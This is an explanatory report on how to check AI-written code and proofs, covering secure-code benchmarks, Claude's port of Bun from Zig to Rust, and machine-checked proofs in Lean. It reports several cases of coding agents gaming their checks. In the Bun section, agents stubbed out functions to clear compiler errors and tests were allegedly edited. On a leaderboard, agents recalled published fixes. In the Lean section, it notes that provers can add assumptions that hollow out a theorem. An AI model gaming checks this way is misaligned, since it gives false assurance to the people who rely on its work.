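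In the safer version, any customer can still download somebody else's receipt by guessing its name. The checker therefore has to split "no exploitable flaw", like "it works", into narrower claims such as "never returns a file from outside the folder" and "never returns another customer's receipt".

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) describes a similar flaw in LocalAI, an application for running AI models. Agents had to fill in missing code, including a function that reads a file from a given address. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests, which requested files outside the permitted folder. The code returned their contents. The project's own fix adds one check that the file is inside the folder, which none of the six models tested had included. GPT-5.6 Sol did test its work, but only with files inside the folder.

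In another task, Kimi-K3 wrote a feature that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It ran 33 checks of its own, none of which used a malicious file. One check led it to fix how the feature handled corrupt archives. The finished code passed all 14 functional tests, but all four attacks succeeded because the parser Kimi-K3 chose lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects on the server.

### Functional tests and attacks on the same programs

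*BaxBench* (Vero, 2025), an early experiment, tested the same code for both correctness and vulnerability to attack. Each of its 392 tasks asks for a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from real Python projects. Human developers had originally written each feature with a vulnerability, which they later fixed. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, produced working code for 57.0% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

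Wu and colleagues' benchmark, LSCBench, covers newer models and seven programming languages. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks for an agent: filling in missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The specification describes what the code should do but leaves out security. The agent can build and run the project but doesn't see the tests.

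Each task averages about 11 functional tests and seven security tests. A security test replays an attack on the running program and looks for its effect, such as a leaked file. The program has to pass every test of both kinds, since a program that doesn't start would resist all the attacks.

| Model | Works | Works and resists | Works, with reminder | Works and resists, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
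| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | – | – |

The last two columns come from a second run, in which each task also included one sentence asking for secure code. Without that sentence, the six models wrote 2,347 working programs, and 1,773 (76%) failed the security tests.

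Every task comes from a place where developers once made a mistake, and the selection of public vulnerabilities favoured those with large fixes, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of all working AI-written code is vulnerable. The results also can't show whether models do worse than people, because the way the researchers chose the tasks means the original human code would score zero. Some of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications. It came third of six, so there is no obvious sign that helping to write them gave it an advantage.

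The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the security company Endor Labs, has a similar gap. Its most secure entry, Cursor with GPT-5.5, scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security. But Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* reports that scoring errors and cheating by agents, including recalling published fixes, had inflated some earlier results. Memory can also lower a score. Security experts who audited failed attempts on LSCBench found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code along with its vulnerability.

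### Rules that nobody wrote down

The models did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts worked and resisted the attacks, compared with 23% for path traversal. In the information exposure tasks, where a program reveals data it should withhold, only one attempt in 144 succeeded. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a careful programmer checks the length of a list without being told to, but can't tell from the code who may see which data.

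OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified treated tests for behaviour missing from the task description as a flaw. LSCBench includes such tests on purpose. That seems fair for path traversal, since no shop owner wants to expose the database password. It is less clearly fair for information exposure, because whether a response may include a customer's phone number depends on the business. In some of these tasks, the agents might have done best to ask for clarification, but they had no way to do so.

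### Asking for secure code

The reminder on LSCBench raised the share of programs that worked and resisted the attacks by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models that got it, but by only 1.1 points for the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It had little effect on how many programs worked. The three larger increases are too big to be chance, so those models evidently knew some precautions that they didn't take by default. Even with the reminder, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs failed the security tests, and information exposure remained one of the lowest-scoring categories. The one-sentence reminder is worth including in the prompt, but the code still needs a security check.

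More specific hints helped less on SusVibes, where the prompt already included a general reminder. Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid in each task. The number of working, secure solutions rose from 22 to 28 out of 186, which could easily be chance, while the total number of working solutions fell from 106 to 103. When they asked the agent to identify the likely weaknesses itself, it produced 93 working solutions, of which 27 were secure.

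The surrounding code may matter as much as the prompt. On LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working, secure code for 20.0% of tasks when it filled in missing functions and 30.7% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that existing code makes an agent more likely to repeat the original mistake.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same C or C++ task in two copies of a project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. When that code was insecure, five models' success rates were 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. The only functional check for these tasks was that the project compiled, so some of the code counted as successful may not have worked.

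In a separate experiment with full functional tests and unrelated applications as neighbours, the gap was 7.8 points. Telling the agent to follow the existing code style made insecure neighbours more harmful. For GLM 5.3, this instruction doubled the loss compared with having no neighbours, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Many developers routinely give this instruction, which seems risky in a project with old vulnerabilities.

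### Static analysis, model review and attempted attack

**Static analysis** means inspecting code without running it, usually by comparing it with patterns of known weaknesses. For the download function, a rule might warn whenever text from a request reaches a command that opens a file. It would correctly flag the first version, but it might also flag the second if the analyser doesn't understand the added check. It could also miss the flaw if the name passed through a database first. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found both false alarms and misses, with results that depend heavily on the language and framework. It doesn't give rates, so a team would need to measure its analyser on its own code.

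A strict rule can still exclude a whole type of attack, which no number of attempted attacks can do. In one LSCBench task, six models wrote a service that runs a system command, and all six versions passed the functional tests. Four supplied the command's arguments as a list. The other two built a line of text for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so an attacker could insert their own command. A rule that bans the shell would catch both unsafe versions without anyone having to think of an attack. If the libraries don't use a shell either, the rule excludes this type of attack for every input.

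**Model review** can find problems that don't match any pattern, such as code that lets a customer download somebody else's receipt. Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable C and C++ code that the same agents had just written, and the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. All of the code was vulnerable, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, and an agent that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Still, the agents recognised most of their own flaws, so a separate review seems worth doing even with the same model.

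Using a different model may help more. Between them, the six models securely solved 198 of LSCBench's 450 tasks, while the best single model solved 113. Wu and colleagues suggest having one model review another's work, but they didn't test it.

A successful attack shows that the code is vulnerable, so in principle testing by attack produces no false alarms. In practice, the test has to check for the right thing. Wu and colleagues found that many existing security tests merely searched the source code for certain words, and one accepted vulnerable code after they added a single comment. They therefore ran every test on a vulnerable program with the lines of the fix pasted in as comments, and kept only the tests that rejected it.

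Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new attacks for BaxBench's tasks. Each attack had to succeed against a vulnerable version of a program and fail against a repaired one. They also reviewed the attacks by hand and found them sound. Fewer programs counted as secure under the new attacks than under those BaxBench's experts wrote, so the experts' attacks had missed some vulnerable programs.

| Check | Measured false alarms | Measured misses | Most useful for |
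|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | No rate in these studies | No rate in these studies | Banning a dangerous construct everywhere |
| Model review | Not measured | About 30% of the agents' own vulnerabilities (Sun and colleagues) | Suspecting flaws that no pattern describes |
| Attempted attack | No rate in these studies | No rate, but BaxBench's expert-written attacks missed some vulnerable programs (von Arx and colleagues) | Confirming a suspected flaw |

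A single measured rate isn't enough to rank the three checks. It makes sense to combine them, using static analysis and review to find suspicious code, then attacking it to see which suspicions are right.

### What a failed attack supports

A failed attack shows only that the program resisted an attacker with that skill, time and access. A more skilled attacker may succeed. GPT-5's attacks worked against some programs that had resisted those of BaxBench's experts. Criminals could also afford better attacks, since Von Arx and colleagues' system creates a new benchmark task, including the attacks, in under two hours and for less than $4 in model use.

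Some flaws can't be found without inside access. An attacker who can only send requests to a website can't see whether it stores passwords as plain text, but one who steals a copy of the database can, so some tests in these benchmarks inspect the stored data directly. But the benchmarks' attacks are written for a specification and have to work on any program that implements it, while a real attacker can study one program for weeks and may be able to read its source code.

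A set of attacks also covers only the weaknesses its designers had in mind. Sun and colleagues point out that passing a test for one type of vulnerability doesn't rule out an undetected flaw of that type or another. One flaw can hide another. In one of their applications, the test for poorly protected data didn't report a problem while a missing permission check was already exposing the same data. It is therefore worth rerunning all the attacks after any security repair.

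A useful report on the download feature would say something like "two testers with the source code and an ordinary customer account spent three days trying to read files outside the receipts folder, and failed". Readers can then see that nobody tried to get other customers' receipts, which the word "secure" would have hidden. The result also applies only to the version they tested. Even the best model on LSCBench, which has three tasks for each vulnerability, avoided only 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three tasks, so one good result from an agent is weak evidence about its next program.

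### Guarantees against a whole class of attack

Some types of flaw can be ruled out for every attacker. In C, a program that reads past the end of a list may reveal whatever is next to it in memory. A memory-safe language, such as Java or Python, checks the position first and raises an error instead. This guarantee holds for every input, provided the language works correctly and the program doesn't rely on unsafe libraries written in C.

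Only 24 of LSCBench's 150 vulnerabilities concern memory safety, and three of those are in Go or JavaScript, where the language prevents the leak but an attacker may still be able to crash the program. Code in Java, Go and PHP, all memory-safe in ordinary use, resisted the attacks less often (10% to 18% of attempts) than code in C (30%). This is mostly because the tasks in those languages involved other weaknesses, so it isn't a reason to prefer C. Both versions of the download function are in Python, and memory safety prevented neither of their flaws.

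A formal proof could also cover path traversal by showing that the second version of `download` never returns a file from outside the receipts folder, whatever name it gets. The proof would have to assume that nobody replaces a receipt with a link to another file between the check and the read. It would rule out downloading another customer's receipt only if the specification prohibited that.

Code can return the right result and still leak information. For one SusVibes task, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a password-checking function for the web framework Django. If an account had no usable password, the function returned immediately, whereas the secure version does extra work so that every login takes about the same time. An attacker who times the responses can find out which usernames exist. A proof that the function always returns the right answer would miss this leak because it doesn't cover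 timing.

Changing a risky design is often easier than proving it safe. If the download feature takes a receipt number and looks it up among the signed-in customer's own receipts, the customer never supplies a file name. That removes both holes, as long as the list of receipts is right.

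## Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, Claude translated Bun from the language Zig into Rust, mainly to get the protection of a memory-safe language. Bun is a JavaScript *runtime*, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests, and it gets over 22 million downloads a month.

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, directed the port and describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He started with 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and ran about 50 Claude Code workflows, loops in which groups of agents write and review code. He merged the result after 11 days. His central claim is that the Rust version behaves the same as the Zig version. He also claims that it has fewer memory bugs, is about as easy to maintain and runs slightly faster.

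Sumner discloses an interest in the outcome. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. Most of the published figures about the port are his own.

### The old program as an oracle

A port suits code-based tests unusually well because the old implementation already supplies the expected results. If the shop had its refund function translated into Rust, it could run both versions on all two million combinations of amount and approval and compare the results, without working out the right answer for any of them. But a faithful translation would pay an unapproved refund of $500.99 just as the original does, and the comparison would find no difference, because it can show only whether the behaviour has changed, not whether it was right to begin with.

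Bun has too many possible inputs to compare the old and new versions on every one, so Sumner relied mainly on its existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and use Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a comment on Sumner's post of the same name, Willison (2026) calls this crucial to the rewrite, because the suite could check whether any new implementation conformed to the old one. Buz, a fork of Bun that still builds with Zig, uses Bun's test runner on its own program.

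| Platform | Test files | Tests | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13, x64) | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 (arm64) | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 (x64) | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

An assertion is a single comparison between an actual and an expected result. Bun's continuous integration ran the test suite on six platforms: three operating systems, each on two types of processor.

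The agents could see all of these tests while they repaired the code, so a perfect score could come from gaming them. A line-by-line translation leaves less room for gaming than a program built from scratch, because any invented shortcut would stand out against the original.

### From a porting guide to a passing suite

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a porting guide. Gergely says the guide was 600 lines long and quotes some of its rules in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* One rule bans Rust's standard modules for files and networking, because Bun does that work itself. Another requires a note wherever an agent has to rearrange the code to satisfy Rust's compiler.

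A second document covered *lifetimes*, the periods during which pieces of memory stay valid. Zig programmers track these themselves, but Rust requires them to be explicit in the code. Agents went through every field of every data structure and proposed lifetimes for the complicated ones, and two other agents looked for faults in each proposal.

Sumner tried three files before translating all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two compared it with the Zig file and the guides, and a fourth applied their corrections. The full run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared a folder and some used commands that undid other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands and restarted. At their peak, the 64 agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

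In the next stage, the agents worked through compiler errors. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 parts that compile separately, and fixing the circular dependencies between them revealed about 16,000 errors. The workflow saved the errors to files and divided them among the agents. Some agents "fixed" errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing, and others wrote long comments defending workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and says both problems stopped within a few hours.

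Once the code compiled, the agents got individual commands working, then turned to the failing tests, first on one machine and later in continuous integration.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Translation finished | Nothing ran |
| Circular dependencies fixed | About 16,000 compiler errors |
| Everything compiled and linked | Crashed on starting |
| First run in continuous integration | 972 test files failed, about 23% |
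| Two days later | 23 test files failed, about 0.6% |
| A day and a half after that | Every test passed on Linux |
| 14 May | Every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged |

The percentages assume about 4,174 test files. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* that Sumner gave a pass rate of 99.8% five days before the merge. If that rate refers to individual tests, about 120 were still failing.

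Sumner checked that the tests were really running before he merged. Three earlier builds had also passed on all six platforms, but his build history shows that the four just before the final one failed on all six. The agents were still changing the code, so these failures may have been ordinary mistakes that they then fixed. But memory bugs are often intermittent, and if some of these failures were too, one clean run could easily have missed a fault.

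Sumner also says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Tests could still have been edited, and Techzine reports complaints that some were changed so that the Rust version would pass. An edit isn't necessarily cheating. One test gives Bun a settings file with tables nested 25,000 deep and checks that it returns an error, because the Zig version ran out of space. The Rust version needed less space and read the file successfully, so the test failed. The new behaviour was arguably better, but somebody had to decide whether to change the test.

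### Reviewers in separate contexts

At least two agents reviewed every change. Each reviewer was another copy of Claude with its own *context window*, the text a model can see while it works. It received the change but none of the reasoning behind it, and its instructions were to assume that the code was wrong and find out how. Reviewers didn't write fixes, and the agents that wrote code didn't review. (During the translation, the reviewers must also have had the Zig files, since their job was to compare the two versions.)

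Sumner's reason for the separation is that whoever writes code wants it accepted, which he thinks applies to Claude as well as to people. A simpler reason is that a reviewer that reads a persuasive explanation of why code is safe may check the explanation instead of the code.

One bug the reviewers caught involved libuv, a C library that Bun uses for input and output. The Rust code called libuv to close a pipe, which libuv does slightly later. In the meantime, Rust automatically freed the pipe's memory because the variable that owned it had gone out of scope. Libuv would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The fix was to stop Rust from freeing the pipe automatically.

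This code compiled without errors because the compiler can't detect that a C library is keeping a pointer. The mistake is easy to make in a line-by-line translation. Zig doesn't free memory automatically, so the same steps would presumably have been safe in the original Zig code.

Sumner describes three such bugs as examples of many. He doesn't say whether the tests would have caught them, or how often the reviewers raised false alarms. He also didn't compare these reviewers with ones that could see the author's reasoning, so the benefit of separate contexts is plausible but unmeasured. Two reviewers running the same model tend to miss the same faults, and any regression that users found later had got past at least two reviewers.

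### What the compiler settles

Rust's compiler is a code-based test of an unusual kind, because it checks properties of every possible run without running the program. Here is an example that it rejects:

```rust
let receipt = String::from("No. 1042");
let view = &receipt;
drop(receipt);
println!("{view}");
```

The second line makes `view` refer to the receipt's memory, the third frees that memory, and the fourth tries to use it. Rust's compiler checks that no reference outlives the data it points to, so it rejects this program. In Zig, the equivalent code compiles, and finding the bug depends on a test or a user reaching that line under conditions that expose it.

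Many of the bugs in Bun's release notes were of this type or involved freeing the same memory twice. Others were leaks, where a program never frees memory it has finished using. Rust prevents many leaks by freeing memory automatically when its owner goes out of scope, but a program can still leak by holding on to data it no longer needs. Sumner acknowledged, in a comment quoted in the forum discussion *bun has been rewritten in rust*, that Rust won't catch all of the listed bugs. The compiler also can't check whether a program does the right thing, so it would accept a refund function that pays everybody.

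### Code marked "unsafe"

Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't check, such as calling a C library or following a raw pointer. The programmer then has to guarantee that the block is correct. Bun needs some of these blocks because it relies on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine.

*slopcoding at 90k github stars*, a critical post from the day after the merge, counts over 13,000 unsafe blocks in Bun, across 56% of its files. Deno, another JavaScript runtime in Rust, has about 3,000 in 27% of its files. Per line of code, unsafe blocks are about twice as common in Bun. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history, finds that the agents were still trying to remove unsafe blocks two days before the merge.

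Sumner replied in July that about 4% of the code was inside unsafe blocks (his line counts give 3.5%) and that 78% of those blocks were a single line. He expects the unsafe share to fall as the team rewrites the translated code in a more typical Rust style. But that share isn't a good measure of risk, because one bad unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses.

Bun had this problem when the Rust port was merged. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* summarises a bug report about `PathString`, a type that stores file paths. Safe code could create a `PathString`, free the memory behind it, and still get a reference to that memory. The compiler accepted this because an unsafe block hid the connection between the `PathString` and its memory. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a proposed fix that marks the function itself as unsafe. This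 warns callers, but each call still has to be correct.

The report used Miri, a tool that runs Rust code slowly and checks for undefined behaviour, which means operations whose result the language doesn't guarantee, such as using freed memory. According to Rust's documentation for Miri, the tool can find such a fault only in the runs it observes, so a clean result doesn't show that the code is sound. Checking unsafe code therefore still depends on choosing good inputs. By July, Sumner's team was running Miri on a growing part of Bun.

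### What continuous fuzzing adds

After the merge, the team began fuzzing all of Bun's *parsers*, the parts that read formats such as JavaScript, CSS and YAML. The fuzzer runs continuously and uses *coverage guidance*: it keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them to make more inputs. When it finds a bug, Claude writes a test that reproduces it and proposes a fix for a person to review. By July, the parsers had run about 100 billion times, and the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

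Rust makes the fuzzer more effective than it would have been on the Zig code. The team compiled the Zig code without bounds checks on macOS and Linux, so a read past the end of a list could go unnoticed. The Rust version stops with an error, which a fuzzer can detect. But the fuzzer covers only one part of Bun, and it can still miss a parser that returns a wrong result.

Sumner says the team had also been fuzzing the old version continuously with a tool for testing JavaScript engines. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, disputes this in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), where he writes that the Bun team told him they weren't fuzzing anything. The two accounts could refer to different periods.

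The team also completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an outside changelog, counts 36 security issues patched in the week of the merge. Some of those issues may have come from the Zig code.

### Nineteen known regressions

By 8 July, users and the team had found 19 *regressions*, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Sumner says that all 19 have been fixed and that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This line is a simplified version of one of them:

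```rust
debug_assert!(add_to_graph(file) == expected);
```

The `debug_assert!` line adds a file to a list and checks the result. The equivalent line in Zig always runs, but a Rust release build leaves out the whole line, including the call that adds the file. As a result, part of Bun's development server stopped working in release builds but still worked in debug builds. A static check for `debug_assert!` lines that change something would have found the bug without any test input.

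Other regressions appeared only with unusual inputs:

- When reading text in the UTF-16 format, which uses two bytes for each unit, the Zig version ignored a leftover byte at the end. The Rust version crashed.
- An agent had left in a placeholder value, with a comment saying that it was temporary. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit.
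- An update command displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr", because Bun processed colour codes after inserting the name instead of before.

Nineteen regressions is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, which seems low for a rewrite of this size. But the count dates from six weeks before the first stable release, when most users of the Rust version had either chosen a preview build or used a program that included one.

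### Use in production and the stable release

Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner writes that it started 10% faster on Linux and that "barely anyone noticed" the change otherwise. Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files, so the Rust version was in use on a large scale. This is good evidence against frequent, obvious failures in the features that Claude Code uses. Sumner did not publish crash rates from before and after the switch, which would have been useful because preventing crashes was one of the main reasons for the port.

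The most useful outside test comes from Prisma, a company that had trouble with Bun's memory use. On a script that reproduced one leak, Bun 1.3.14 passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. A database connection problem that had made Prisma's servers lock up after a pause also no longer occurred. Both faults were known beforehand, so the test supports the claim about fewer memory problems more than the claim that everything else stayed the same.

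The first stable Rust release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August. In *Bun 1.4*, jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026) say the release fixes over 2,900 issues compared with version 1.3. On 10 October, Sumner (2026) listed another 166 fixes in *Bun v1.4.3*. These totals don't separate faults introduced by the port from older bugs, so we can't use them to update the figure of 19. As of December 2026, there doesn't seem to be an independent audit of the whole port.

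### A million lines that no one read in full

The merge added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, which would be fast for a careful review, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read them. Kelley calls the result a million lines of "unreviewed slop". heise's *AI Porting* points out that Sumner had said nine days before the merge that there was a very high chance all the code would be thrown out.

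Sumner replies that agents reviewed every line, and that he checked whether they were catching real differences. He also read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the Zig. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends this procedure as serious engineering, citing the trial run and the way Sumner corrected the process when agents misbehaved. I would not call the code "unreviewed" on this evidence, but the same model that wrote it did most of the review.

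Kelley's best argument is that if the test suite was good enough to catch mistakes in a million new lines, the Zig version shouldn't have had so many bugs. Part of the answer is that the suite was mainly meant to show that behaviour hadn't changed, which it can do fairly well even if the old behaviour included bugs. But the old bugs show which situations the tests miss, such as rare errors and unlucky timing, and new mistakes in those situations would probably get through too.

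### Maintainability and speed

Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old code, and that anyone who understands the Zig will understand the Rust. His example, a function from the part of Bun that handles JavaScript names, does match closely. But there is more code to maintain. In *AI and Rust triggers*, cracauer@ counts 732,281 lines of Rust after the merge, 27% more than the 574,563 lines of Zig. Kelley also asks how long Bun now takes to compile. His own Zig compiler, which has about 600,000 lines, builds from scratch in 16 seconds and rebuilds in 90 milliseconds after a small edit. Sumner's post gives no equivalent figures, though they would be easy to measure.

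*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint by long-time user Piirainen from just before the stable release, lists a series of missed release dates and over 5,000 open pull requests. In the previous month, a bot had made about 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. The backlog suggests that the project was hard to manage in August, but the volume of the bot's output could have caused that regardless of the quality of the Rust code. A better test of the code would be whether engineers who didn't work on the port can find and fix faults in it without Claude's help.

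The claim about speed is easier to check. *I've Given Up on Bun*, by Hulk in Public, quotes Sumner's description of the merge, which says benchmarks were "between neutral and faster". In July, Sumner measured gains of 2% to 5% on web servers and build tools. He attributes them to link-time optimisation, which improves code across separately compiled parts of a program, including parts in different languages. Kelley replies that Zig has supported this for as long as Bun has existed. If so, the change of language may not be why the new version is faster.

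The same caution applies to the larger gains in Bun 1.4. Jarred and colleagues report that start-up time on Linux fell from 10.9 to 5.1 milliseconds, and Four Signals' *Bun 1.4's Rust rewrite cuts script startup time from 10.5ms to 4.2ms* (2026) cites a similar benchmark result. But the release also changed how Bun allocates memory and when it cleans up unused objects, and the team credits those changes with much of the drop in processor use.

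### What remained open at the merge

| Claim | Checks that bore on it | Position on 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Existing test suite; reviewers comparing the Zig and Rust code | Supported for the cases tested; open for the rest |
| Memory safety | Compiler for safe code; review and some Miri runs for unsafe code | Open, with over 13,000 unsafe blocks and at least one that made safe code unsafe |
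| Maintainability | Sumner's own reading and judgement | Open |
| Speed | The team's benchmarks | Supported by the team's figures; no outside measurement |

Sumner doesn't report running the old and new programs side by side on newly generated inputs, which would have been a stronger check of the claim that they behave identically. The old version's output would have served as the expected result for cases that no test covered. For example, a generator that made UTF-16 files of random length would have produced an odd number of bytes about half the time, and the Rust version would have crashed almost immediately. Anyone can still run this comparison on versions 1.3.14 and 1.4 using features that both have, but they would need to decide whether each difference is a regression or a fix.

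## Mathematical proofs and machine checking

Tests could only show that the Rust version of Bun behaved like the original on the inputs somebody tried. Mathematicians use proofs to settle claims about infinitely many cases. For most of history, the only way to check a proof was to have other mathematicians read it. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs mechanically, and most of the results in this section rely on one called Lean.

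A proof assistant can settle claims that no test suite can, but somebody still has to make sure that it checked the right claim.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is the shop's approval rule in Lean, in whole cents, with a theorem about it:

```lean
def needsApproval (cents : Nat) : Bool := decide (cents > 50000)

theorem above_limit (cents : Nat) (h : cents > 50000) :
    needsApproval cents = true :=
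  decide_eq_true h
```

`Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The theorem is that `needsApproval` returns true for any natural number `cents`, given a proof `h` that `cents` is above 50,000. The last line is the proof. It uses a fact from Lean's library, that `decide` returns true whenever its condition holds.

Lean checks the theorem in three steps:

1. It translates the statement and the proof into a small internal language with a fixed set of rules.
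2. A small program called the *kernel* goes through the translated proof and confirms that every step follows from a rule, a definition or an earlier theorem.
3. If the proof ends at exactly the statement of the theorem, Lean accepts it. One bad step is enough for a rejection.

Longer proofs usually rely on *tactics*, programs that search for the steps. A tactic may have bugs, and Lean code written by an AI system may be wrong, but the kernel checks whatever proof they produce. People therefore only have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to study and for other teams to rewrite independently.

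Because `cents` stands for any natural number, a single Lean check covers every amount without trying each one, including the $12,000 refund that the loop over two million combinations left out. If the function dropped the cents, as the original did, by testing `cents / 100 > 500`, the theorem would be false, because 50,099 / 100 is 500 in Lean's whole-number division. The kernel should then reject any attempted proof. But if an AI system fails to find a proof, the theorem may be false or just hard to prove.

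The theorem also applies only to this Lean function. A shop that runs the Python version needs some other reason to believe the two versions agree.

### Where 3 − 5 equals 0

Every function in Lean has to return something for every input. Subtracting 5 from 3 has no answer among the natural numbers, so Lean's designers made the result 0. This makes some odd statements provable:

```lean
example : ∃ n : Nat, n < 5 ∧ n - 5 = 0 :=
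  ⟨3, by decide⟩
```

In words, the statement is that some natural number n below 5 satisfies n − 5 = 0. The proof uses 3 as a witness, and the kernel confirms that 3 < 5 and 3 − 5 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, only 5 satisfies n − 5 = 0, so the statement is false as most people would read it. Replacing `Nat` with `Int`, Lean's name for the integers, restores the ordinary meaning, and the statement can no longer be proved.

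Suppose a shop owner wants a guarantee that refunds never push the till below zero. Someone who stores money as natural numbers could write this as `till - refund` is at least 0, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. But when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it returns 0 if the result would be negative. A $600 refund from a till with $400 in it therefore leaves 0 in Lean and a $200 shortfall in the shop. The theorem is true for every refund, but it doesn't protect the owner from a shortfall.

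Similar problems arise in more advanced mathematics. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, define n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so any later use of 1/(n + 1) is meaningless. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A natural-looking translation therefore sets n to 0 and 1/(n + 1) to 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that is undefined in the original text.

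Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can tell in every case whether a definition of this kind succeeds. People presumably can't either. The proof concerns a translator that must handle every possible text, so it matters less for ordinary theorems. A careful translator can make "such an n exists" an explicit assumption of the theorem, or decline to translate.

### Assumptions and axioms

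A theorem's assumptions can also make it prove too little. A statement about every refund that is both above $500 and below $400 holds whatever the function does, because there are no such refunds. An AI system whose only goal is to get a proof accepted may add an assumption that makes the theorem easy to prove or leaves it with no cases to cover.

A program can catch some of the shortcuts. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. Lean also lets anyone declare a new *axiom*, a statement it accepts without proof. An axiom that 0 = 1 would make every statement provable. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof uses `sorry`. An evaluator is needed to compare the assumptions and definitions with what the mathematician meant.

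For the AI formalisation leaderboard on Lean's website, software checks the submitted solutions, but new problems go through a careful review before they join the benchmark.

### Textbooks that Lean accepted

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues describe how Lean users disputed the results after reading the statements. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy reported that he couldn't find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Meta claimed about 60% for the algebraic geometry book, but Brian Nugent found that the theorems it had proved appeared to be exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

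These are forum comments about individual books, quoted in a paper that argues such translations are unreliable, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. Still, readers quickly found mistakes in code that had passed the kernel. Meta had also checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. Evidently, models could miss mistranslations on a large scale, at least in early 2026.

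### A correct formal proof from a wrong argument

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean checks only the formal proof, not the proof that people read. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Setting x = 0 shows the mistake, since p(0) is 1 but the product is −1. The right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1.

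When asked to write the faulty proof in Lean, GPT-6 Astra returned a proof based on the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone told only that the proof "has been verified in Lean" would probably conclude that the written version was correct.

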